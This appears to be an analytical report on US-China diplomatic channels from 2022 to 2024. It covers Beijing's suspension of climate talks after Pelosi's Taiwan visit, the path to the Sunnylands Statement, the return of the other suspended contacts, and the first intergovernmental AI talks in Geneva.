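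Events over the next few months mostly supported the less worried group. Wang Wenbin said on 10 August that China would keep its 2030 and 2060 carbon targets and stay active in the UN negotiations. Xie listed plans the government had already drawn up for the energy, industry, building and transport sectors. China's coal use approached record highs that August because heatwaves and drought had strained its power supply, not because of the break with Washington.

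The two envoys also stayed in touch. Xie said on 10 November that unofficial exchanges on climate "were never interrupted", according to S&P Global (2022), but The New York Times described months of silence before COP27. Schonhardt reported in *Biden's thaw with China could shape the climate talks* (2022) that Kerry had held informal exchanges with Xie in the weeks before the Bali summit. Accounts from both sides therefore support contact in those weeks, but the evidence for contact in August and September is mainly Xie's word. Neither envoy could use such exchanges to convene the working group or agree on a text.

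Beijing left economic contacts off the list. Knickmeyer and colleagues noted that it had not interrupted trade talks, in which it hoped Biden would lift Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods.

### The audit agreement

On 26 August 2022, three weeks after the announcement, China's securities regulator and finance ministry signed a protocol with an American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee the audits of listed companies. It had been trying for more than a decade to inspect accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, but Chinese authorities had obstructed it. The protocol gave the board full access on paper.

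The terms favoured the American side. Inspectors could choose which firms and audits to examine without consulting Chinese authorities. They could see complete audit papers, keep information they needed and take testimony from everyone involved. According to the PCAOB (2022), its chair, Erica Williams, ordered her inspectors to be ready to start work in China by mid-September but warned that the agreement was only a first step.

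China had a strong reason to sign. Under a law Congress passed in 2020, a company faced a ban on trading in the United States if the board could not fully inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. The board had made one negative finding in 2021 and had to reassess by the end of 2022. Roughly 200 companies, worth about $1 trillion to $2 trillion, were at risk, according to the law firm White & Case in *PCAOB and Chinese Authorities Sign Agreement, Taking First Step Toward Complete Access*.

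The audit agreement is a good example of cooperation that Beijing kept separate from Taiwan. It went ahead even though American lawmakers and a state governor were still visiting the island in the second half of August. That is evidence against the broad claim, which Chinese officials had made since January 2021, that cooperation in one area cannot thrive while the whole relationship is cold. But the agreement was closer to a concession under a deadline than to joint work on a common problem, so we can infer little about goodwill from it.

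### The argument over blame

Kerry said on the day Beijing announced the suspension that it "punishes the world, particularly the developing world", and that "no country should withhold progress on existential transnational issues because of bilateral differences", as quoted in *U.S.-China diplomatic breakdown clouds outlook for global climate progress*. China's embassy in Washington answered that the United States "cannot represent the whole world", according to China Daily.

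Wang Wenbin and Xie gave Beijing's fuller reply. Wang said that China had warned Washington well in advance, that Pelosi had made the trip with the American government's "connivance and support", and that the United States must bear all the consequences. Xie held the United States "fully responsible". He answered Kerry's charge by arguing that America had itself punished the world in 2001, when it rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the first major treaty on cutting emissions, and in 2020, when it left the Paris Agreement. He added that the United States had emitted more over time than any other country, and that rich countries had not delivered the $100 billion a year in climate finance they had promised to provide poorer ones by 2020.

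Kerry's charge was probably too strong. It depended on the talks producing emission cuts that would now be lost, but the working group had not yet met and both countries' domestic policies continued. At the end of August, Kerry praised China for having "generally speaking, outperformed its commitments", according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Envoy John Kerry Seeks Restart to US Emissions Talks With China*. The suspension more plausibly delayed work the two governments had planned to do together, above all on methane.

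China's defence of the suspension had a similar problem. Officials insisted that the world would lose nothing, because China was still meeting its targets and attending UN meetings. If so, Washington would lose little either, beyond being disappointed. But if losing the talks did do harm, some of it fell on countries that had no part in Pelosi's visit. Xie's account of American failures does not resolve this problem.

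Wang and Xie had a better argument about solar panels. Both said that US restrictions on Chinese solar companies, imposed over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, had damaged climate cooperation. Mo told S&P Global that, in China's view, Washington did not treat climate as a standalone subject either and had increasingly tied it to trade and national security. There is some truth in this, though solar panels are directly connected to climate policy and Pelosi's visit was not.

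Beijing stated its conditions for resuming the talks only after Kerry publicly asked Xi to restart them. On 31 August, the foreign ministry told Reuters that Washington must "dispel the negative influence" of Pelosi's visit, and called this "an indispensable condition" of climate cooperation (The Business Standard, *US must dispel Pelosi's 'negative influence' before climate talks*). Qin Gang, China's ambassador in Washington, said the United States would have to change its behaviour towards Taiwan and prevent further escalation (Bloomberg, *John Kerry 'Hopeful' of China's Return to Climate Change Talks*).

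Neither statement specified an American action that would be enough to reopen the talks. Beijing did not publicly demand an apology, a halt to arms sales or a ban on visits by members of Congress. Because the condition was vague, Washington would have found it hard to meet, but Xi could keep the talks closed for as long as he liked, then declare the condition met and reopen them without a visible American concession.

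### Why Beijing chose these contacts

No Chinese official publicly explained how the government had drawn up the list. The best evidence comes from the Chinese interviewees in Scobell and colleagues, who saw it as a rejection of the Biden administration's habit of dividing the relationship into competition, cooperation and confrontation. They said China would cooperate when that served its interests, but would halt cooperation on other issues if Washington threatened "the core of its core interests".

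On this reading, climate was an obvious target because it was the leading example of the cooperation that Washington hoped to protect from other disputes. Suspending the talks directly challenged the idea that such cooperation could be kept separate. The explanation fits what Wang Yi had told Kerry in 2021. However, a government-affiliated institute collected it after the event, from interviewees who may not have taken part in the decision.

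Domestic politics may also explain the suspension. Xi expected a third term as leader at the Communist Party congress, due from 16 to 22 October, and several American interviewees thought he could not risk looking weak over Taiwan. The American researchers described much of Beijing's messaging as a performance for several audiences, including Xi himself and the Chinese public. Their Shanghai colleagues disagreed, arguing that the repeated warnings before the visit were a sincere attempt to influence Washington. Both views can be partly right, because a measure that impresses the public at home can also show a foreign government that its conduct has consequences.

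Neither explanation accounts for Beijing's decision to continue the trade talks and sign the audit agreement. If it had wanted only to show anger, or to prove that all issues are connected, it could have broken off the talks or refused to sign. It seems to have considered its own losses as well.

A simple rule, offered here only as an illustration, combines these motives. Suppose a government suspends a channel when

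S > L + R

where S is the value of the signal it sends, L is what the government itself loses by stopping the contact, and R is the cost to its reputation. The numbers below are invented and have no unit.

| | S | L | R | L + R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Suspend |
| Audit inspections | 5 | 9 | 1 | 10 | Keep |

Suspending the climate talks sent a valuable signal because Kerry had shown how much he wanted them. China lost little directly, since its energy policy did not depend on the talks. The damage to its reputation was larger, because Xi wanted other countries to see him as a climate leader, but Beijing limited it by promising to stay in the UN negotiations. Refusing to sign the audit agreement would have sent at least as clear a message to American investors. But it would also have brought some 200 companies closer to losing access to American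 markets, and that loss to China would have far outweighed the value of the signal.

Under the same rule, Beijing might not have suspended the talks if the working group had already been running projects that Chinese agencies valued. L might then have been 4 instead of 1, bringing L + R to 6, and the suspension would not have been worthwhile.

The result can also change over time. A signal loses value once everyone has received it, while the damage to reputation may grow as a large UN conference approaches. If S falls from 5 to 2 and R rises from 2 to 3, resuming becomes the better choice. Those changes would fit the autumn of 2022, when the party congress had passed and COP27 was about to begin, but they do not prove that Xi reasoned this way.

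The rule has serious limits. Nobody can measure S, L or R separately from the decision they are meant to explain, so anyone who knows the outcome can choose numbers to match it. The rule also treats the signal and the loss as independent, although a threat may impress nobody if the government making it has nothing to lose by carrying it out. Beijing announced eight measures together, and part of their effect may have come from how many there were. The rule counts harm to other countries only if it damages China's reputation.

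It is unclear whether suspending the climate talks worked as a signal. The Chinese interviewees credited the military exercises with deterring the next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, from visiting Taiwan, and he met its president in California instead. They did not make the same claim about the suspension, which may have added little to the effect of firing missiles over Taiwan. Beijing still used the same method in 2024, when it suspended arms control talks because of another dispute over Taiwan.

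### COP27 and the Bali summit

Kerry said at the end of August that he and Xie were "solid friends" but that the order to suspend the talks had come "from the highest level" in China. In October he said Biden and Xi would have to restart the formal talks themselves.

COP27 opened in Sharm el-Sheikh on 6 November with that question unsettled. *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak* (Bearak and Friedman, 2022) reports that the two envoys met at least three times over the next few days, once beside a hall where national leaders were giving speeches and once in a VIP room. Kerry described these as "informal talks" and said he was ready to negotiate.

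The limits of such conversations showed in one of the conference's main disputes, over whether to create a fund to pay poorer countries for climate damage they could not prevent. Kerry had said publicly that China should contribute, but Xie told reporters on 10 November that no American had raised the subject with him. "Maybe they are embarrassed", he added.

Biden and Xi met in Bali, Indonesia, on 14 November, 101 days after the suspension. It was their first meeting in person since Biden had become president. They agreed to "empower key senior officials to maintain communication and deepen constructive efforts" on climate change and other subjects, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022). In the Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022), the two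 countries would work together for the success of COP27 and their financial teams would *continue* their dialogue, a further sign that Beijing had never broken off economic contact.

Neither account states explicitly that the climate talks would resume. Alden Meyer of E3G thought the American wording seemed to allow Kerry and Xie to resume talks. When asked later that week whether formal talks had restarted, Kerry replied, "Yes, we are talking", as Kottasová reported for CNN in *Kerry: Formal climate talks between US and China have resumed at UN summit*.

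The envoys needed this signal because neither had the authority to settle the dispute over Taiwan. Xie could discuss methane with Kerry, but he could not decide that Washington had done enough about Taiwan. If he had resumed formal talks on his own, he would have overruled China's top leadership on the subject it considers most sensitive. Kerry was under no order to suspend the talks, but he could not offer anything on Taiwan in return for resuming them. Only Xi could drop the condition, and a meeting with Biden gave him an occasion to do it.

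Washington had probably not met the condition. In Bali, Biden said that American policy on Taiwan had not changed and objected to China's "coercive and increasingly aggressive actions". In its account, China emphasised his assurances that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence and would not use the island to contain China. Biden had given such assurances "on many occasions", as Xi noted, so they were hardly a new concession. Xi called Taiwan "the first red line that must not be crossed". Neither government named any of the other seven contacts on the August list in its account, and some of them stayed closed for another year or more.

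## November 2022 to November 2023: from the Bali summit to the Sunnylands Statement

At the Bali summit in November 2022, Biden and Xi gave Kerry and Xie permission to talk, but the envoys did not hold a full negotiation until July 2023. The two leaders had told their officials to keep in touch on climate, but had not set a date, agenda or deadline for the working group that the envoys had planned in Glasgow. COP27 ended within a week and both envoys went home. After that, they could negotiate in person only if one visited the other's country and both governments approved the trip.

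Xie's illness also held up the work. Kerry told Foreign Policy magazine that Xie had "something of a stroke" in January 2023 and could not work for about a month and a half, as quoted in Climate Home News' *Despite Taiwan and spy balloon tensions, China invites US for climate talks*. Thom Woodroofe of the Asia Society said much depended on the two envoys, asking, "If not them now, then who?" Both had the standing to get results, but Xie was unwell, Kerry was talking about retirement, and a Republican might win the White House in 2024.

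Washington also set conditions. In early May, Kerry said that Biden had authorised a visit to China but that Beijing first had to publish its methane plan and move further away from coal (Ratz, Marsh and Volcovici, 2023, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry says China has invited him for talks*). Unlike Beijing's condition about Taiwan, these demands concerned the subject of the talks. Kerry went to Beijing in July before the methane plan was published, so he dropped at least one of them.

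### The balloon and the unanswered call

In early February 2023, a high-altitude Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian weather balloon. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing that Washington had announced after the Bali summit. On 4 February, a US fighter jet shot the balloon down off South Carolina.

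The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate five days later that China had declined (Ratner, 2023, *Statement by Ely S. Ratner*). He said lines between the two militaries were "particularly important in moments like this". A Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, explained that the "irresponsible and erroneous" American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

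Tan's reasoning resembled what Zhao Lijian had said about climate in January 2021, when he told Washington to create favourable conditions for cooperation. Both treated good relations as a precondition for contact. That view is plausible for joint research on methane, which can wait, but it works badly for calls between defence ministers, who need them most when relations are poor. Beijing had not put such calls on its August 2022 list, so a channel's absence from the list did not guarantee that Beijing would answer.

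Washington also withheld contact to show displeasure when it postponed Blinken's trip. Kerry had argued for keeping climate talks separate from other disputes, but his government never applied that principle to diplomacy in general.

The climate talks stalled after the balloon incident, though neither government formally suspended them over it. Climate Home News blamed the balloon and Taiwan for the lack of meaningful engagement, and *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement* (Li Shuo, 2023), written for the Asia Society, lists the "balloon incident" beside the 2022 suspension as a cause of disruption. This supports the more modest part of the Chinese argument, that bad relations wear down cooperation even if nobody orders it to stop. The balloon's contribution is hard to judge because Xie was ill for many of the same weeks.

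### Tsai's meeting with McCarthy

The channel faced a closer test on 5 April 2023, when Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, met House Speaker Kevin McCarthy at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library in California. Beijing had warned against the meeting, according to Michigan Public's *Taiwan's President Tsai meets Kevin McCarthy despite China's warnings* (2023). McCarthy held the same office Pelosi had held, but the provocation was milder. Washington described Tsai's visit as a transit stop, and Woodroofe thought that meeting in McCarthy's home state was less offensive to Beijing than meeting in Congress or Taiwan.

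China's military response was still large. CSIS's *Analyzing China's Escalation after Taiwan President Tsai Ing-wen's 2023 U.S. Transit* describes exercises around the island from 8 to 10 April. Taiwan counted 91 Chinese military aircraft on the last day, up from a peak of 66 in August 2022. This time China fired no missiles over Taiwan and declared no exclusion zones around it. It also sanctioned the Reagan library and other organisations (Wu, 2023, *China sanctions Reagan library, others over Taiwanese President Tsai's U.S. trip*).

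Beijing did not touch the climate channel. Later in April, Xie spoke to Kerry online and invited him to China.

How much restraint this took is debatable. CSIS noted that Beijing announced no new suspensions of dialogue with Washington, but cautioned that there may have been little left to suspend, since seven of the eight contacts on the August list had yet to resume. Climate talks, the eighth, had resumed, and Beijing chose not to suspend them again. That choice is the best evidence from this period that a dispute over Taiwan need not stop climate talks.

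There are other explanations for the choice. The channel was barely active that spring, so suspending it would have sent a weak signal. China was also trying to repair relations with Europe. French President Emmanuel Macron and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen were in China from 5 to 7 April, and the main exercises started the day after they left. CSIS suggested that the diplomatic backlash after August 2022 had also influenced Beijing. Beijing did withhold one form of contact by not answering an American request for a call between Biden and Xi.

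### Kerry in Beijing, July 2023

Kerry held talks in Beijing from 16 to 19 July 2023, on his first trip to China since September 2021. Blinken and the treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, had already visited. The Diplomat inferred from this order that a general thaw had made the climate talks possible, and concluded that climate could not be isolated from the wider relationship. The timing only partly supports this conclusion. Xie issued his invitation in April, when Blinken's trip still had no new date, so the wish to talk about climate came before the thaw, but the visit itself could not happen until relations improved.

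Hong Kong Free Press, citing Chinese state television, reported that Kerry and Xie talked for about four hours on 17 July. The next day, Kerry met Premier Li Qiang and Wang Yi, by then the Communist Party's top foreign policy official. He also met Han Zheng, who had become vice president, but did not meet Xi.

Kerry repeated the American position to Wang, who replied that climate cooperation had great potential but could not be achieved without the support of the two peoples and "the general environment of China-US relations". Wang also asked Washington to adhere to the one-China principle and "properly handle the Taiwan question", according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese diplomat meets US special presidential envoy for climate* (2023). He had made the same argument in 2021, using the image of an oasis and a desert.

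Li Qiang raised the matter more gently. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2023), he hoped the two countries would "respect each other's core concerns", a phrase that for Beijing includes Taiwan, and explore "more pragmatic institutionalized cooperation". CSIS's *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China* says the second phrase may be a hint that Beijing would revive the working group.

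The Diplomat found China's position ironic. Beijing often asks its neighbours to keep disputes, such as those over its border with India or its claims in the South China Sea, from impeding cooperation elsewhere. Yet it insisted on linking disputes and cooperation in its dealings with Washington. China's support for keeping them separate seems to depend on which side stands to gain. Beijing had also sounded less firm about climate earlier. In March 2022 Qin Gang, then ambassador in Washington, said that climate cooperation could "inject more positive energy" into the relationship, which is close to what Kerry believed.

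While Kerry was in Beijing, Xi spoke at a national conference on environmental protection. He called China's carbon commitments "unswerving" but said the path, pace and intensity of its efforts "should and must be determined by the country itself", in the words of China Daily's *Xi stresses building Beautiful China, advancing modernization featuring human-nature harmony* (2023). CSIS thought this was probably a response to Kerry's calls for bolder targets. Kerry answered that the United States was not "dictating anything to anybody" and was following the science.

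Wang made cooperation with Washington conditional on relations between the two countries, while Xi denied that Washington had any say over China's emissions. If Xi meant it, talks with the Americans could do little to improve China's climate policy except help with measures that Chinese leaders already wanted.

The visit ended without a joint statement or concrete agreement. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 27 July 2023* (2023) described it as the first substantive climate discussion between the two countries since the suspension, but without a breakthrough. Kerry said he had aimed to "unstick" the talks, and by that modest standard he did quite well. *Commentary on July 2023 U.S.-China climate meeting outcome in Beijing* (Hultman, Cui and Zhu, 2023) reported that the envoys agreed on areas for joint work and planned two more meetings before COP28, the UN climate conference in Dubai that winter.

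Coal was the hardest subject, for reasons that had little to do with Taiwan. Kerry would have struggled to get a promise on it that summer even if relations had been excellent. He praised China's rapid growth in renewable energy but warned that new coal plants undid some of the benefit. Chinese officials were worried about blackouts. Carbon Brief reported that drought had cut China's hydropower output by nearly 23 percent in the first half of 2023, and that thermal generation, mostly from coal, had grown by 7.5 percent. According to CSIS, China had issued more permits for new coal plants in 2022 than in any year since 2015.

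### The Sunnylands Statement

Contacts increased in the autumn. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a climate-focused trip to China in October. Kerry and Xie then met from 4 to 7 November at Sunnylands, the California estate where Obama had hosted Xi in 2013. China released its methane plan at about the same time, a year later than it had intended.

On 14 November, the day before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, the two governments published the 25-point *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023). The table lists the main plans for joint or parallel work and the limits of each.

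| Subject | Plan | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Working group | Start the group, with projects on energy, methane, reuse of materials, forests, and low-carbon cities, states and provinces | No date for a first meeting |
| Renewable energy | Support efforts to triple world capacity by 2030 and speed up construction at home | Neither country promises to triple its own capacity |
| Carbon capture | At least five large projects in each country by 2030 | The countries "aim to advance" the projects, which need not be finished |
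| Methane | Carry out national plans, begin technical cooperation immediately, and develop methane actions or targets for the 2035 pledges | No figure for cuts |
| Other gases | Cooperate on nitrous oxide, phase down hydrofluorocarbons and set efficiency standards for new cooling equipment | No figure for cuts |
| States and provinces | Support work on power, transport, buildings and waste, with a high-level event in the first half of 2024 | No funding |
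| Forests | Halt and reverse forest loss by 2030, partly by enforcing bans on illegal imports | No new laws |

Kerry and Xie had announced this working group in Glasgow in November 2021. In the English text, the countries "decide to operationalize" it. The Chinese text, in Tsinghua University's *关于加强合作应对气候危机的阳光之乡声明* (2023), uses *qidong*, an ordinary word for "start". The governments were agreeing to start a group that they had agreed to set up two years and four days earlier, in the Glasgow declaration. Its tasks were mostly unchanged, except that members would now carry out joint projects as well as choose them.

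Carbon capture had not been among the main plans in Glasgow. It means trapping carbon dioxide at a power station or factory, then using it or storing it underground. It appeals to countries that expect to burn coal or gas for a long time, which may be why the two governments found it easier to agree on five projects each than on any limit on coal.

China's most important concession was to agree that its next pledge under the Paris Agreement, which sets targets for 2035, would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. The United States said the same of its own pledge. According to *The new U.S.-China climate statement*, by Hultman, Cui and colleagues, China had not previously included gases other than carbon dioxide in its targets. Li Shuo said the change would give China the same type of target as developed countries and make its progress easier to track. China did not say how large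 the cuts would be.

Li also saw progress in the statement's sentence on electricity. It says both countries intend to build renewable energy fast enough to speed up the replacement of coal, oil and gas, and "thereby anticipate" a meaningful absolute fall in power-sector emissions during the 2020s, after they peak. Before the statement, China had promised only that its carbon emissions would peak before 2030. Li thought its willingness to discuss what came after the peak showed growing confidence that the peak would come early. But "anticipate" makes the sentence more a forecast than a promise, and the Chinese text similarly uses a phrase that means "can expect".

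Cooperation may be easiest where each country benefits whatever the other does. For example, the two countries plan to promote policies that cut both greenhouse gases and pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which would give each country cleaner air.

### Coal, money and protection from other disputes

The word "coal" appears in only two of the 25 points, once in a sentence about replacing coal, oil and gas in electricity generation and once in a list of subjects for COP28. The statement sets no end date for coal power and no limit on new plants, although Hultman and colleagues counted more than 130 gigawatts of coal capacity under construction in China. It reaffirms the Glasgow declaration but adds nothing to the coal phase-down China had listed there.

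Li Shuo concluded that neither side had made a "groundbreaking domestic commitment", unlike in the joint statements of the Obama years. He attributed this to political constraints in both countries and their poor relations. The statement welcomes a new fund for climate damage in poorer countries without saying who should pay into it. Kerry had wanted China to contribute, but Beijing had refused.

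The Sunnylands Statement opens by recalling the Bali summit and mentions neither Taiwan nor the 2022 suspension. More importantly for the working group, the governments did not agree to keep it running during disputes over other subjects. Kerry and Xie would lead it, as before, and officials from ministries and agencies could take part. Until those officials had projects they wanted to protect, Beijing could suspend the group as easily as it had suspended the talks in 2022.

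### From Sunnylands to COP28

The United States and China also used the statement to prepare for COP28, where countries would complete the first global stocktake, a review of their collective progress under the Paris Agreement. Its longest point describes what the two governments wanted in the final decision. Hultman and colleagues thought such "pre-discussed language" could help build consensus among the other countries. Li called the agreement "insurance" for the conference, though he warned that it touched only lightly on many of the disputes there.

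On fossil fuels, the two countries wanted the decision to "send signals" about the energy transition, and added "renewable energy, coal/oil/gas" in brackets. They had agreed that the decision should mention fossil fuels, but not on what it should say about them, which left that to the negotiators in Dubai. On 13 December, nearly 200 countries adopted a decision that called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems and a tripling of renewable capacity by 2030. It also encouraged countries to cover all greenhouse gases in their next pledges.

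All of this resembles the Sunnylands text, but that does not prove Sunnylands caused it. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, had already backed the tripling goal, and Germany had proposed it for COP28 in the spring. The link is more convincing for the pledges on all gases, because China had been one of the major emitters whose targets left some out. The statement probably also made it harder for either of the two largest emitters to keep fossil fuels out of the Dubai decision. That decision went further than Sunnylands on coal by asking countries to speed up the phase-down of coal power without carbon capture, a request first made at the Glasgow conference.

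### How long the interruption lasted

The length of the interruption depends on what counts as its end. Kerry and Xie received permission to resume formal talks in Bali, 101 days after the suspension on 5 August 2022. Their first full negotiation, in Beijing on 17 July 2023, came 346 days after the suspension, and a new joint statement came 466 days after it.

Accounts differ on when the talks resumed. Ratz and colleagues wrote in May 2023 that China had "briefly suspended" the talks and then resumed them, whereas CSIS treated Kerry's July visit as the official restart. Beijing formally refused to talk for 101 days, but the longer figures matter more to anyone interested in the climate work itself.

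Pelosi's visit explains only part of the 466 days. The formal freeze accounts for just over a fifth of them. In the 245 days between Bali and the Beijing talks, the balloon, Xie's illness and Kerry's own conditions all caused delays, and the envoys then needed another 120 days to agree on a text. Still, the suspension did lasting damage because it came just before the working group's first meeting, when both envoys were able to work and the balloon had not yet appeared. They needed more than a year to get back to the same point.

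### The return of the other contacts

At their summit on 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi welcomed the envoys' work and agreed to resume military talks and cooperation against drugs, and to hold talks on AI. The table lists the eight contacts that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cancelled or suspended in August 2022, in order of their first publicly known return.

| Contact | Sign of return | Date | Days from 5 August 2022 |
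|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Permission in Bali, then full talks in Beijing | 14 November 2022; 17 July 2023 | 101; 346 |
| Counternarcotics | Regular contact, then the first meeting of a new working group | December 2023; 30 January 2024 | 543 to the meeting |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Two-day meeting at the Pentagon | Early January 2024 | About 520 |
| Transnational crime | Meeting of ministers in Vienna | 18 February 2024 | 562 |
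| Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Charter flight to Shenyang | 30 March 2024 | 603 |
| Military maritime safety meetings | Working group in Honolulu | 3–4 April 2024 | 607 |
| Theater Commanders Talk | Video call | 9 September 2024 | 766 |
| Legal assistance in criminal matters | China reports cooperation on individual cases | By 25 September 2024 | 782 at most |

The defence talks had last taken place in September 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks* (2024), and the maritime meetings in December 2021, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024), so their return is easy to identify. The return of police cooperation is harder to date. After the Vienna meeting, Washington reported commitments on "continued law enforcement cooperation", as quoted in RTHK's *Beijing urges US to end harassment of Chinese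 students* (2024), which suggests that some work was already under way.

AP (2024) could not establish when cooperation on deportations had resumed. The March flight used a small jet that typically seats 14, and a larger one later returned 116 people, according to ABC News' *US deports 116 Chinese migrants in first 'large' flight in 5 years* (2024). The evidence is vaguest for legal assistance, where the only sign of renewed cooperation is a phrase in the Chinese government's *China, U.S. agree to maintain communication on law enforcement* (2024), which lists "cooperation on individual cases" among the results of police contacts. That may describe something narrower than the formal legal assistance Beijing had suspended.

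Beijing let the climate talks resume first, a year before the summit that reopened most of the other contacts. One likely reason is that suspending them probably hurt China's reputation more than suspending the other contacts did. Few foreign governments cared as much about whether China took back its migrants from the United States. The fact that climate change is a shared problem may not have protected the talks from suspension, but it probably shortened the suspension. This is a guess, because only one of the suspended contacts dealt with such a problem.

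Beijing also had less to gain by keeping the climate talks closed. Its leverage on migration grew as US border officials arrested more than 37,000 Chinese nationals at the southern border in 2023, ten times the previous year's number. On drugs, Washington removed a Chinese police forensic institute from a trade blacklist the day after the summit, and Beijing's foreign ministry cited the end of those sanctions when it announced new action against fentanyl, as Liu Zhen reported in the South China Morning Post. That bargain concerned police work on both sides and had no visible connection to Taiwan.

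The order in which the remaining contacts resumed may reflect little more than scheduling. American and Chinese defence officials used their January 2024 meeting partly to plan the year's other exchanges, so it naturally came before the maritime talks and the commanders' call. Whatever the reason for the delay, the maritime meetings, which are meant to prevent accidents, remained suspended during the balloon incident and the April 2023 exercises.

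Calls between commanders were the last military contact to return, more than two years after Beijing cancelled them. Bloomberg's *Chinese, US Military Chiefs for South China Sea Hold Call* (2024) reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who led American forces in the Indo-Pacific, spoke to General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theater Command, whose area includes the South China Sea. Paparo said he hoped to speak to other Chinese theatre commanders. They included the head of the Eastern Theater Command, which had run the April 2023 exercises around Taiwan.

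## 2024: the first AI talks, and arms control talks suspended over Taiwan

Official talks on AI grew out of efforts to repair relations after the balloon incident. Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, a day after the Sunnylands Statement. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The White House listed AI alongside the military, drug and climate contacts that Beijing had closed in 2022, but the two governments had no earlier AI channel to reopen.

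Xinhua, in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), reported the agreement in two sentences. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang Yi had accepted the need for cooperation and authorised the talks, but that their sense of urgency was "considerably lower than ours". The newspaper's report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), also draws on the memories of four people who attended the first meeting.

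### The Geneva meeting

About nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). Each government then published an account of the meeting, and the table compares the two. The American account is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the full Chinese account, but the Chinese quotations here come from a shorter official English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

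| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Other bodies present | Commerce Department | Science and industry ministries, main planning agency, internet regulator, Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
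| Aim for AI | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems | Technology that is "beneficial, safe and fair" |
| Global governance | Build "global consensus" | A global framework and standards, with the United Nations as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" in the field of AI |

Neither government gave details of its complaint. In a commentary on the meeting, Geopolitechs took "misuse" to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses, and expected China to bring up US export controls on AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States had restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, citing their military uses.

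The participants' memories support the second guess. They told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The newspaper named only one participant, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department, so this may be mainly the American version. The Japan Times gave a warmer account nine days after the meeting, reporting that both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer. Both accounts can be true if the Chinese officials worried about nuclear accidents but not about AI escaping human control.

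The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no project. Geopolitechs called the meeting "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but described a calm discussion as a success when relations were so tense. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, agreed that the Geneva meeting had brought no significant results, but wrote that the officials had identified areas of risk that needed more work.

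A senior American official credited the talks with more in the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), saying they had "paved the way" for China to co-sponsor an American resolution on AI at the United Nations and for the United States to co-sponsor a Chinese one. But the American resolution dates from March 2024, two months before the Geneva meeting, so only the preparations for the meeting could have helped with it.

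Several analysts blame the poor result on who attended. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) says Washington brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while Beijing brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also describes a mismatch, which it says turned the discussion to politics and trade.

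The attendance lists only partly fit this explanation. Yang was a diplomat, but the Chinese delegation included officials from the bodies that regulate AI and fund research on it. Chhabra and Center themselves worked on national security and diplomacy, and the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, also attended. The two governments' different aims probably mattered more than the officials' expertise, since engineers on both sides would still have had to decide whether to discuss chips.

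Singer writes that in 2024 Washington rejected the idea of "chips for safety", an exchange of looser export controls for Chinese safety commitments. Developers need chips to train and run advanced models, so this link was more direct than the one between methane and Taiwan, and harder to avoid. Kerry could tell Wang Yi that Taiwan was outside his remit, but the American officials in Geneva could hardly say that chips had nothing to do with AI. Sullivan thought Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap", and the export controls gave Chinese officials a reason to think so.

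### The AI talks as a support for the relationship

The newsletter Geopolitechs argued that Beijing approached the AI talks much as it had approached the climate talks, mainly as part of its relations with Washington and only secondarily as a matter of AI safety. It based this view on Beijing's choice of Yang's department, which manages relations with the United States, to lead the talks rather than the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which normally negotiates on the global governance of AI. Two years later, the newsletter's *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* described the talks as a "cooperation pillar" within the wider relationship.

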